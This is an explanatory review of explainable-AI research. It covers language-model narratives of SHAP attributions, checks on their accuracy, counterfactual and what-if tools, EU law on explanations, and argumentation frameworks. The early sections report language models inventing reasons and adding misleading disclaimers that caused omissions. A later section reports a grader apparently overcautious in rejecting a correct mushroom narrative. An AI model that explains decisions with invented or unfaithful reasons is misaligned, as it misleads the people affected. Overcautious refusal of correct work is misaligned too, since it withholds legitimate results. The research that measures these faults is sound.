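Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found invented reasons in narratives explaining why a model expected certain students to fail. GPT-4o-mini told some students in poor health that their health could affect their ability to focus, even though the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often assured law school applicants that race and gender had played no role, and did so more often for non-white applicants. This disclaimer also led to omissions. Under a 250-word limit, narratives that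 included it mentioned 11 per cent of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 24 per cent for narratives without it.

### Checking a narrative against its source

A narrative is faithful if it accurately reflects the numbers it retells, and plausible if it sounds convincing. Faithfulness is easier to check because the source is a table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model, the extractor, to read the narrative and list each input it mentions, with the rank, sign and value that the text gives. A simple program then compares the list with the attributions. For each of the three properties,

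accuracy = correct claims / inputs for which the narrative makes such a claim

A narrative about the loan applicant might read, "Her income of 50 thousand was the main obstacle, followed by her payment record. Her debt of 8 thousand helped slightly." Only debt is ranked correctly, so rank accuracy is 1/3. The single swap between income and missed payments counts as two rank errors. The signs for income and missed payments are right but the sign for debt is wrong, so sign accuracy is 2/3. The text gives two values, both correct, so value accuracy is 2/2.

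Deleting the sentence about debt would raise sign accuracy to 100 per cent, so evaluators need to count omissions separately. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this and found that the five language models they tested mentioned between 94 and almost 100 per cent of the inputs they were supposed to cover.

The extractor can make mistakes too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested theirs on 60 narratives written from shuffled attributions, and it flagged every one. But shuffling can put several errors into one narrative, so the test may be a poor measure of how often the extractor would miss a single subtle error. The extractor also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that members of the research team had written by hand, and seven of those did contain errors or ambiguous wording. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

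None of this covers invented reasons, which have no entry in the table to compare with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "exercise is healthy". The measure worked on isolated sentences that the researchers had made absurd by hand. It did not work reliably on narratives of reversed attributions, probably because the language models found plausible wording for the absurd claims. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tried the same measure and dropped it as uninformative. (This is a different He from the one behind the loan study.)

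Human raters can judge the whole text but find correctness hard to assess. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues had 9 experts and 11 laypeople annotate 20 excerpts from real dialogues about a credit model and a diabetes model. Each excerpt came with two answers to the user's question, one from the original system's templates and one from an OpenAI language model. Raters also saw the underlying explanation and were told to count anything absent from the material as incorrect.

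| Mean rating, from 1 to 5 | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both groups found the generated answers more plausible and more useful. Experts rated them less correct, while laypeople's correctness ratings showed no reliable difference. But the raters barely agreed about correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even the three most consistent experts reached only 0.02, and the three most consistent laypeople 0.04. Experts agreed somewhat more on the SHAP answers (0.30), where their ratings of the two kinds of answer also differed most.

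The poor score for SHAP answers is partly due to how Feustel and colleagues presented the data. They gave the language model a description of a bar chart whose axis they had flipped to help lay users, and the model sometimes gave the colours their usual meaning instead. A plain list of signed numbers would have avoided that problem.

In Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues, GPT-4o writes the narratives, and separate calls to GPT-4o grade their accuracy, completeness and style. The accuracy grades matched human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives. However, the team had adjusted the grading prompt on those same 50 narratives until agreement was high enough, so the 96 per cent agreement is probably optimistic. An early version of the prompt regularly missed wrong signs when the values were right.

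The grader also rejected correct narratives. It gave every narrative in one set about computer files a zero for accuracy, perhaps because they used phrases like "the larger file size" and the grader had no information about typical sizes. It also rejected a correct account of why a model classified a mushroom as poisonous. Zytek and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-4o overcautious about mushrooms, but they did not test this.

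### How often narratives are wrong

In Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' 2024 tests on football, credit and student data, four leading language models got at least 96 per cent of the signs right. Rank accuracy was lower, at 82.4 to 92.5 per cent. With a brief prompt containing the same data, sign accuracy fell to between 77 and 92 per cent.

Asking a model to match a writing style can also make its explanations less accurate. Explingo's narratives averaged 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy when the prompt contained no examples of the desired style and 3.1 when it contained five handwritten examples, though some of that drop may come from the grader's mistakes.

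Van den Bulck and colleagues provide the most recent rates, from November 2026. Five language models described the three largest SHAP attributions for 100 people with unfavourable predictions in each of four datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct claims.

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, German credit data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
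| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |

With three inputs per narrative, Claude's sign errors affect at most about 4 narratives in 100, while GPT-4o-mini's affect at least 29. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may well do better. The small models still matter, because an organisation that doesn't want to send applicants' data to an outside company may run one itself.

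The sampled cases were also harder than those in everyday use. To get enough unfavourable predictions, the researchers lowered the threshold on some datasets, to as low as a 10 per cent predicted risk of failing in the student data. In a third of the student cases, all three of the largest attributions pointed towards passing, so the language model had to explain a prediction of failure using three factors that made failure less likely.

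In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the German credit data, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o-mini never described either effect correctly. Some students who had never failed a class read that their record showed past challenges.

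The errors affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, one to five years of experience was favourable in every case, but GPT-4o-mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives gave the right sign for the most important input for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Changing the employee's stated age had almost no effect on the same kind of error, so the error came from the input values, not the group label.

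Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already provoked this behaviour on purpose by reversing the signs of all the attributions before passing them to the language model. Scoring goals, for example, then appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. Depending on the model, the written explanations gave 15 to 31 per cent of the signs in their original direction. In the student data, the models most often corrected the sign for past failed classes, where the reversed claim was hardest to believe.

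This kind of error is especially harmful in decision support, where a surprising sign is often what the user most needs to see. In Weld and Bansal's pneumonia case, a language model that reported asthma as raising risk, as intuition suggests, would hide the predictive model's defect from the doctor who could have corrected it.

### A faithful account of a poor explanation

All these scores compare the narrative with the attribution, so they cannot detect when the attribution itself misdescribes the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure faithfulness to the prediction model only if the SHAP table is fully faithful to it.

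Suppose a faulty approximation of the loan model assigns −0.4 to debt, −0.2 to income and −0.1 to missed payments. The language model writes that debt was the main obstacle, followed by income and then the missed payment. Its text scores 100 per cent on rank, sign and value accuracy. An officer who trusts the text might advise the applicant to reduce her debt to the average of 7 thousand, which would leave her score at −0.5. A clean payment record, which the text mentions last, would have raised her score to 0.2 and got the loan approved.

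Checking the attribution requires running the model, as TalkToModel's faithfulness test does. An interface that checks only its narratives may therefore make users too confident in its explanations.

The advice can be wrong even when the narrative matches the attribution and the attribution matches the model. If the bank has recorded someone else's missed payment in the applicant's file, SHAP will correctly report its effect on the score, and the language model will correctly describe that effect to the officer, even though the resulting refusal is a mistake.

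### Whether narratives help

Martens and colleagues found that people like explanations written as stories and can learn from them. In a survey, 66 lay respondents rated the stories convincing 93 per cent of the time. Another 68 lay respondents answered questions about a credit model, some with a story and some with a SHAP plot. They picked the right summary of the model's reasons 84 per cent of the time with stories and 34 per cent with plots. When asked how changes to two inputs would affect the decision, they got 65 per cent right with stories and 49 per cent with plots.

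In the last question, respondents gave the credit decision they would make themselves. Their decisions matched the model's 44 per cent of the time with either format. Matching the model doesn't make a decision right, so the survey can't show that stories improve decisions. It does suggest that lay readers find prose easier to understand than a SHAP plot.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured decisions directly. In it, 320 people judged whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

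GPT-4o made the prediction and gave its own reasons for it, rather than describing the output of SHAP or any other method, so there was no table to check the text against. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to fluent reasons, whether or not those reasons are faithful.

Explanations did not reliably change accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with the neutral explanation than with none. They also followed it somewhat more often with the persuasive explanation than with none, but the evidence for that increase fell short of the usual standard. Stronger persuasion did not increase reliance, contrary to what Marusich and colleagues had predicted.

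An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which suggests that explanations made participants worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. This needs confirmation in a study designed to test it. RAIR and RSR cannot be used here because participants saw the prediction before giving any answer.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied narratives that language models wrote from SHAP attributions for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. They describe the narratives as "trust heuristics", meaning cues that raise confidence without helping the reader judge. But no people took part in any of the five experiments. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also judged them, so the results describe two language models rather than human trust.

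| Task for the language-model judges | Correct without narrative (%) | Correct with narrative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the forecast moves when inputs change | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
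| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

Only the drop in the last row was statistically reliable. The differences in the other rows were small compared with their margins of error, so narratives may have a modest benefit that the experiments could not detect.

In the placebo experiment, some judges read a narrative about a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for judges who read the correct narrative and 3.81 for those who read none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The evidence is thin, since the increase with the wrong narrative was small and narrowly missed statistical significance.

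For the last task, the researchers falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones, then reran the forecast and SHAP. The attributions correctly described what the model had computed from the false data, and the narratives presented them as if they made sense. The judges detected half as many of these forecasts when they were shown the narrative. The loan officer had the same problem with the wrongly recorded payment, but no one has yet tested whether people would be misled in the same way. The finding applies more directly to systems like Explingo, where one language model grades another's text.

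### Templates, checked generation and visible numbers

The safest way to avoid narration errors is to use a fixed template instead of generating the text freely. A template for the loan model could read: "Compared with the average applicant, [input] of [value] [raised or lowered] the score by [amount]." Software copies the sign, order and value from the table. Any mistake in the template's wording affects every applicant in the same way, so the designer can correct it once.

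Templates are less pleasant to read, as the ratings in Feustel and colleagues' study show. But the study's templates were technical and somewhat unpolished, so better writing might close part of the gap. For a question with a standard answer, such as why the applicant was refused, the loss of fluency seems acceptable. Templates are less suitable for questions their designers did not foresee.

Checked generation keeps the free text but tests it before the user sees it. In He and Martens's system, one component writes a narrative, another extracts the ranks, signs and values, and a rule-based comparison sends any errors back for revision. Of 100 deliberately weak narratives, 30 contained errors at the start. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number with errors fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two.

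Simple feedback that named the input and the type of error worked best here, leaving 3 faulty narratives, compared with 9 for detailed instructions from another language model. Adding a component to improve the text's flow lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets.

The figure of 3 depends on the same extractor that guided the revisions, so any error it consistently misses would survive and go uncounted. He and Martens checked the extractor for false alarms but not for missed errors. They also tried a vote among five extractors from different companies, which improved the results for four of the five language models. Neither version checks for invented reasons or advice, so a narrative can pass even if it invents the claim that the applicant struggles to plan ahead. Leaving the request for reasons out of the prompt would help.

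Showing the numbers beside the text lets readers check one against the other. One data scientist in Martens and colleagues' survey said that checking a story against the numbers was easier than writing one. Lay readers may be less able to do this check. In Feustel and colleagues' study, laypeople had the source explanation available and still rated the generated SHAP answers almost a point higher for correctness than experts did, although technical faults hid the SHAP graphs from some participants.

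Explingo can handle a doubtful narrative without relying on the reader. If the narrative's grade falls below a set threshold, the interface hides the text and shows the ordinary SHAP graph. If it hides a good narrative by mistake, the officer loses only some convenience, so designers can set the threshold high.

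## What can people learn by changing the inputs themselves?

When a loan officer changes an input, the new score comes straight from the loan model. She doesn't need a language model to describe the result, so none can reverse its sign or invent a reason for it. But she has to choose what to change and work out what the new score means.

Exploration can start from the inputs or from the output. In what-if exploration, the officer changes an input and sees the new output. In a counterfactual search, she names the output she wants, and the software looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would produce it. Somebody first has to decide what counts as a small change.

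### How the search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search as a minimisation problem. With limits on what may change, it reads

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ A

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the output the user wants (for the loan, any score of 0 or more). The function d measures how far apart x and x′ are. The set A contains the altered versions that the designer allows. For example, the designer might keep an applicant's age fixed and accept only whole numbers of missed payments.

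In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise a single quantity:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real case. The software solves this for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to the target. Training a model uses the same kind of optimisation to fit the model's weights to the data, but this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the data instead.

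Any of three single changes would get the loan applicant approved, and which is smallest depends entirely on d. The spreads and months in this table are made up for illustration.

| Measure of distance | Income 50 → 65 | Debt 8 → 2 | Missed payments 1 → 0 | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units the bank records | 15 | 6 | 1 | Missed payments |
| Units divided by the spread among applicants (20, 4 and 0.8) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Income |
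| Months the change would take her | 36 | 6 | 24 | Debt |

All three answers are true of the model, but the bank's units are arbitrary. If it recorded debt in tens of thousands, the change in debt would shrink to 0.6 and become the smallest. Dividing each change by the spread among applicants removes the dependence on units and treats a change as small if applicants often differ by that much. The number of months is closer to what the applicant cares about, but the bank would have to guess it.

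The result also depends on how the measure combines several changes. Adding up absolute changes tends to alter only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to read, while squaring them first favours many small changes. With the spreads in the table, a squared measure that allowed fractions would give an income of 57.9, a debt of 7.2 and three-quarters of a missed payment.

Wachter and colleagues recommend using absolute changes, each divided by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. This doesn't work for inputs that are usually zero. If more than half of the bank's applicants have never missed a payment, for example, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the designer needs another measure of spread.

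Their experiment on law students shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and the search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared changes in the original units, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice what a normal scale allows, and an exam score of 20.6. With the recommended measure, it kept the grade-point average the same and raised the exam score to 34.9. Exam scores vary far more than grade-point averages, so a measure in original units counts an enormous jump in grades as a small change.

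The search also gave race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers therefore ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. For both Black students in the examples, this result changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. Nobody can act on advice to change race, so someone defining A to produce practical advice would hold race fixed. But the search would then change only those students' exam scores or grade averages, and would no longer reveal the bias.

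### What the tools let users do

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google tool for exploring how a model's output changes with its inputs. A user loads a trained model and some sample data, selects a case, edits its values and reruns the model. The tool shows the new score and how much it has changed. It can also plot the score as one input varies across its range, and show two models side by side.

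The What-If Tool finds a counterfactual by picking the most similar case in the loaded data that the model classified differently, rather than by constructing an altered case. By default, it measures similarity by dividing the difference in each numeric input by that input's standard deviation and adding up the results.

An example with census data shows why users need more than one of these functions. A neural network predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. It was less likely to predict a high income for people with small capital gains than for people with none or with large ones. Changing one person's data revealed only part of this pattern. Raising the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 lifted the predicted probability from 0.336 to 0.991, which on its own would suggest that the network treats higher gains as a sign of higher income. The most similar person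 whom the network classified as a high earner had no capital gains, and the plot showed the full pattern. About 90 per cent of the people in the data had no capital gains.

Two other tools are narrower. As Wexler and colleagues describe them, Prospector lets users edit a case and explore partial dependence plots, but relies on the inputs being independent of one another. Gamut offers many ways to test hypothetical cases, but only for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The loan model is a simple additive model that uses straight lines as its curves. Each edit is therefore more informative, because five thousand more in income adds 0.2 to anybody's score. In a neural network, the same edit might help one applicant and hurt another, so testing one case may tell a user little about the next.

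The What-If Tool is not aimed at a typical loan officer. Wexler and colleagues originally also had journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind, but the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, so most of its users turned out to have some experience of machine learning.

The What-If Tool is still available but shows few signs of active development. PyPI's *tensorboard-plugin-wit* (2022), the download page for one version, dates release 1.8.1 to January 2022, and PyPI's *witwidget*, the page for the notebook version, still offered 1.8.1 in August 2026. The *what-if-tool* page on ecosyste.ms, a software index, records a change to the code in September 2024. By late 2025, PAIR, the Google group behind the tool, had archived one of its other projects but not this one.

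### When a change to an input misleads

Changing one input leaves the others unchanged, even if the inputs normally move together. Suppose that among the bank's customers, each extra thousand of income goes with 0.4 thousand more debt. Applicants who earn 65 and otherwise resemble this applicant would then owe about 14, and their score would be −1 + 2.6 − 1.4 − 0.8 = −0.6, the same as hers. An applicant with an income of 65 and a debt of 8 would be unusual. The loan formula scores such an applicant consistently, but a more flexible model that had seen few similar people in training might give an almost arbitrary score.

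Designers can limit the search to plausible cases. In an experiment on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues kept every input within the range that appeared in the training data. This rules out a grade-point average of 8.4 but not an odd combination of ordinary values. The What-If Tool is safer because it shows only real cases. However, real people differ in several ways at once. The nearest approved applicant might have an income of 54, a debt of 5 and no missed payments. Only the missed payment is decisive here, since the differences in income and debt would not change the decision on their own, but the comparison does not show this.

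A realistic edit can still mislead people, because it shows how the model responds, not what would happen in the world. In the pneumonia model that Weld and Bansal discuss, a doctor who added asthma to a patient's record would see the predicted risk of death fall. This accurately shows how the model behaves, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma protects patients. Weld and Bansal suggest adding an input that records whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient. After retraining, the same edit would probably raise the predicted risk.

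The loan applicant has a similar problem. If she borrows 6 thousand from a relative and uses it to pay down her recorded debt, her score rises to 0 and the model recommends approval. But she still owes as much as before, so her ability to repay has hardly changed. Reaching the target may not even get her approved, because the bank may have replaced the model by the time she reaches it.

A causal model can address part of this by specifying which inputs affect which others, so the software can update the affected inputs when a user changes one. If a higher income leads customers to borrow more, entering an income of 65 would raise the applicant's debt to 14 and show another refusal. But if older customers simply tend to have both higher incomes and larger debts, a pay rise would not change her debt, and an income of 65 would be enough for approval. The bank's data could show the same correlation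 in both cases, so the data alone cannot establish which causal model is right.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations are useful without a causal model. Building an accurate one is extremely difficult, even for a few measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They add that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and an error in one entry need not affect the rest. A causal model does seem unnecessary for that purpose. If the bank lost the applicant's payment, "no missed payments" is the comparison she needs, though it is no use as advice if she did miss the payment, since she cannot change the past. They concede that causal models may help experts with other decisions, such as which treatment would lower a patient's risk.

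There are also many true counterfactuals for the same decision. An income of 60 with a debt of 6 brings the applicant's score to exactly 0, and so do countless other combinations. Whoever chooses which one to show the applicant directs her attention to particular inputs. A lender could truthfully tell every applicant about income and never mention an input it would rather not defend.

Wachter and colleagues propose offering a diverse set of options by running the search from different random starting points and keeping the distinct solutions. This works when the search can end at several separate solutions. For a weighted sum like the loan model, it would normally reach the same solution from every starting point, so the designer would have to let only one input change at a time, which produces the three options in the table. A longer list gives the applicant more choice but also more to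 read, and it still leaves out most combinations.

Users who choose their own inputs may try too few cases. Suppose the officer enters incomes of 55, 60 and 64, and the screen shows only the advice. She sees three refusals and may decide that income makes no difference. If the screen also showed the scores (−0.4, −0.2 and −0.04), she would see that approval was close. Showing the score prevents this mistake, but not the one in the census example, where the score rose as a user would expect.

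An interface could suggest what to try next, ideally a test that might contradict the pattern the user has seen so far. If a user has raised capital gains and seen the probability rise, for example, the software could suggest setting them to zero. It can find such tests by computing the probability across an input's whole range and looking for points where it switches between rising and falling. This takes little computation for one input, but the number of possible tests grows quickly when inputs interact.

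### How people use these tools

What-if exploration can work very well for someone with a definite expectation. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a large technology company who examined a model already in use by editing individual cases and looking at the plots. The researcher expected one input to have a large effect, but its plot was completely flat in every case. A bug had been keeping the input from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed for some time. The tool's own makers chose to report this success, so it shows that such a discovery is possible but not how often it happens.

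Even professionals often misread explanations of models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using either SHAP plots or plots from a generalised additive model. They had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. Participants identified 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. They rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

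Some participants explained the oddities away. One ran extra tests on the data, found that the results matched SHAP's on age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the tests used the same altered data as the model, so the match was not evidence that the ages were right. A loan officer could make the same mistake by trying more and more inputs on a model that had learned from faulty records, because the results would all be consistent with each other.

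Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their ratings of its readiness for use were not reliably lower. Of all participants, only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single case, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

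Neither tool in this study let people edit an input and see how the prediction changed, and the survey participants could not explore for themselves. The results therefore do not show that what-if exploration fails. It might have helped, because a changed prediction is easier to interpret than a SHAP value. Kaur et al. (2024) list the What-If Tool among interactive toolkits and write that people misuse and over-trust interpretability tools, but they are judging such tools in general.

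More recent work suggests that experience changes the mistakes people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists study a model of who survived the Titanic. Participants could write their own code and had SHAP plots and tables of counterfactuals. Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model. Two of them drew opposite conclusions about whether men or women were more likely to survive, and the one who was wrong then used that conclusion to confirm an individual prediction.

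The experts started with hypotheses and tested them, for example by removing data points to see whether a pattern shifted. But many stopped consulting the plots once they felt they understood enough, and several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. Novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and experts 74.2 per cent, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. All participants were 30 or younger, so even the experts were early in their careers.

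Experts liked the counterfactual tables because the tables let them compare cases and form their own hypotheses. Novices called the complex displays cluttered or confusing and preferred simple bar charts, although they gradually got better at reading the complex ones. What-if tools that show a diverse set of counterfactuals may therefore suit experts better than novices, even though experts need that variety least.

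People who can change the inputs may still focus on the ones they already expect to matter. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan found that, among participants predicting whether defendants would reoffend, those with interactive explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race.

### What EU law says about different inputs

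In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations as something companies could offer without revealing how their models worked. They argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court has since interpreted the law differently.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (C-203/22, 2025) concerns a mobile phone company that refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more than it already had. The information it had given her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

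The Court held that people in this position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The loan formula at the start would fit in a letter, but most applicants would need help to use it.

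Under the judgment, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This remark does not appear in the formal ruling at the end. The Court of Justice's unofficial press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Lenders therefore have good reason to consider counterfactual explanations, but the judgment does not require them, and it does not mention letting people try out changes for themselves.

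A single counterfactual may also fall short of what the Court does require, which is an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. If the bank tells the applicant only that an income of 65 would have led to approval, she does not learn that debt and missed payments counted too. Listing all three changes would be better, because she would learn which inputs mattered and roughly how much, and could check each against her own records. The GDPR gives her a separate right to see the data itself.

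She would learn even more from a what-if tool, which a lender might resist. If the tool displayed exact scores, she could recover the whole loan formula from four of them: her own score and one more after changing each of the three inputs in turn. Recovering a complicated model would take many more queries. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

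The right in this case applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A bank that used the model only for decision support could therefore argue that the applicant has no such right. That argument would be weaker if the officer always followed the model's recommendation.

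## What do formal argumentation and dialogue rules add to machine explanation?

A what-if tool can show the loan applicant that a clean record would get her approved, but it can't settle whether her record is wrong because, as she claims, the bank lost her payment. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI, represents a dispute like this as a graph of arguments and computes which can be accepted. Dialogue protocols add rules for which moves each party may make and when, and for how the dialogue ends. These methods try to formalize the way people explain things to each other in conversation.

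### Working out which arguments stand

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. What an argument says plays no part in the calculation. Only its place in the graph counts. The loan dispute starts with three arguments:

- A: Refuse, because she missed a payment.
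- B: The bank made an error, and she did pay.
- C: No error is on record.

B attacks A, and C attacks B.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S can defend it, meaning that some member of S attacks each of its attackers. Write F(S) for all the arguments that S can defend. The grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's answers to what a reasonable person should accept, comes from starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

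F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}

Nothing attacks C, so it needs no defence and enters first. C defends A by attacking B, so A enters second. The third round adds nothing, so the refusal stands.

The applicant now obtains a letter from the bank that confirms the error. This is argument D, and it attacks C:

F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D}, F({B, D}) = {B, D}

The argument for refusing the loan is no longer accepted, and anyone can trace why in the graph. The letter defeats the claim that no error is on record, so her claim of an error stands and defeats the reason for refusing. Removing one reason for refusal doesn't amount to approval, so the officer still has to correct the record and rerun the model.

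Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The principle's main weakness is that an argument nobody answers will stand whether or not it is true, so a forged letter would work as well as a real one until somebody challenged it.

The bank might reply that its files outrank any letter. C and D would then attack each other, every argument would have an attacker, and the grounded extension would be empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their own members. Here there would be two, {A, C} and {B, D}, one for each side of the dispute.

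One way to break such a tie is to rank the arguments. *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) describes a standard version, in which an attack fails if its target ranks strictly above the attacker. If the bank's policy ranks signed letters above its own files, C's attack on D fails and the refusal is defeated again. But somebody has to write that policy, because the calculation takes the ranking as given.

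### Giving arguments a strength

Evidence is often fairly good or rather weak, which a choice between standing and falling can't express. Graded argumentation gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own, then adjusts the score for the arguments that attack or support it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule for this called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the attackers into one number:

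a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

With no attackers, a is 0. Two attackers with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.7, so each extra attacker adds less than its full strength. The supporters combine in the same way into a number s. An argument with base score b then has

strength = b − b · (a − s) if a ≥ s

strength = b + (1 − b) · (s − a) if s > a

Attacks push an argument's strength towards 0, and supports push it towards 1. The calculation for the loan dispute uses made-up base scores and a rule that the refusal stands if its strength is above 0.5. It starts at the outer end of the graph and works inwards.

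| Argument | Base score | Strength without the letter | Strength with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: the bank's letter | 0.9 | not in the graph | 0.9 |
| C: no error is on record | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.05 |
| B: the bank made an error | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.05 = 0.57 |
| A: refuse | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.56 | 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.57 = 0.344 |

The letter overturns the refusal again, but now only if its base score is high enough, which with these numbers means above 0.25. A bank that gave every document from a customer a base score of 0.2 would leave the refusal at 0.512. It could invite applicants to object, process each objection correctly, and still refuse them. Setting the base scores therefore gives as much power over the outcome as supplying the arguments.

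### Where the arguments come from

The oldest source is a set of rules written by experts. *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) presents a chatbot for CONSULT, a decision-support system that helps patients with long-term conditions manage their treatment. Logical rules encode the clinical guidelines, while health records and wearable sensors supply the facts about the patient. CONSULT fits these into templates called argument schemes. Under one scheme, a patient should consider a treatment if it promotes the goal, given the facts about her. Each scheme has critical questions, such as those about side effects, which act as attacks on the argument.

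In one of their examples, three antibiotics could treat a patient's chest infection. Amoxicillin can cause joint and muscle pain, which the patient is sensitive to. Azithromycin is unsafe for the patient, who has heart problems. The patient has taken cefalexin before without trouble, so the system recommends it. Here the graph is the system's real reasoning, because the software uses the graph itself to pick the treatment. If someone encoded a guideline wrongly, the explanation will contain the same wrong rule that the system used.

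The tool in *argument based plan explanation* also generates arguments from rules to explain plans to non-technical users. But if a separate program made the plan, the arguments may give good reasons for it without showing how that program found it.

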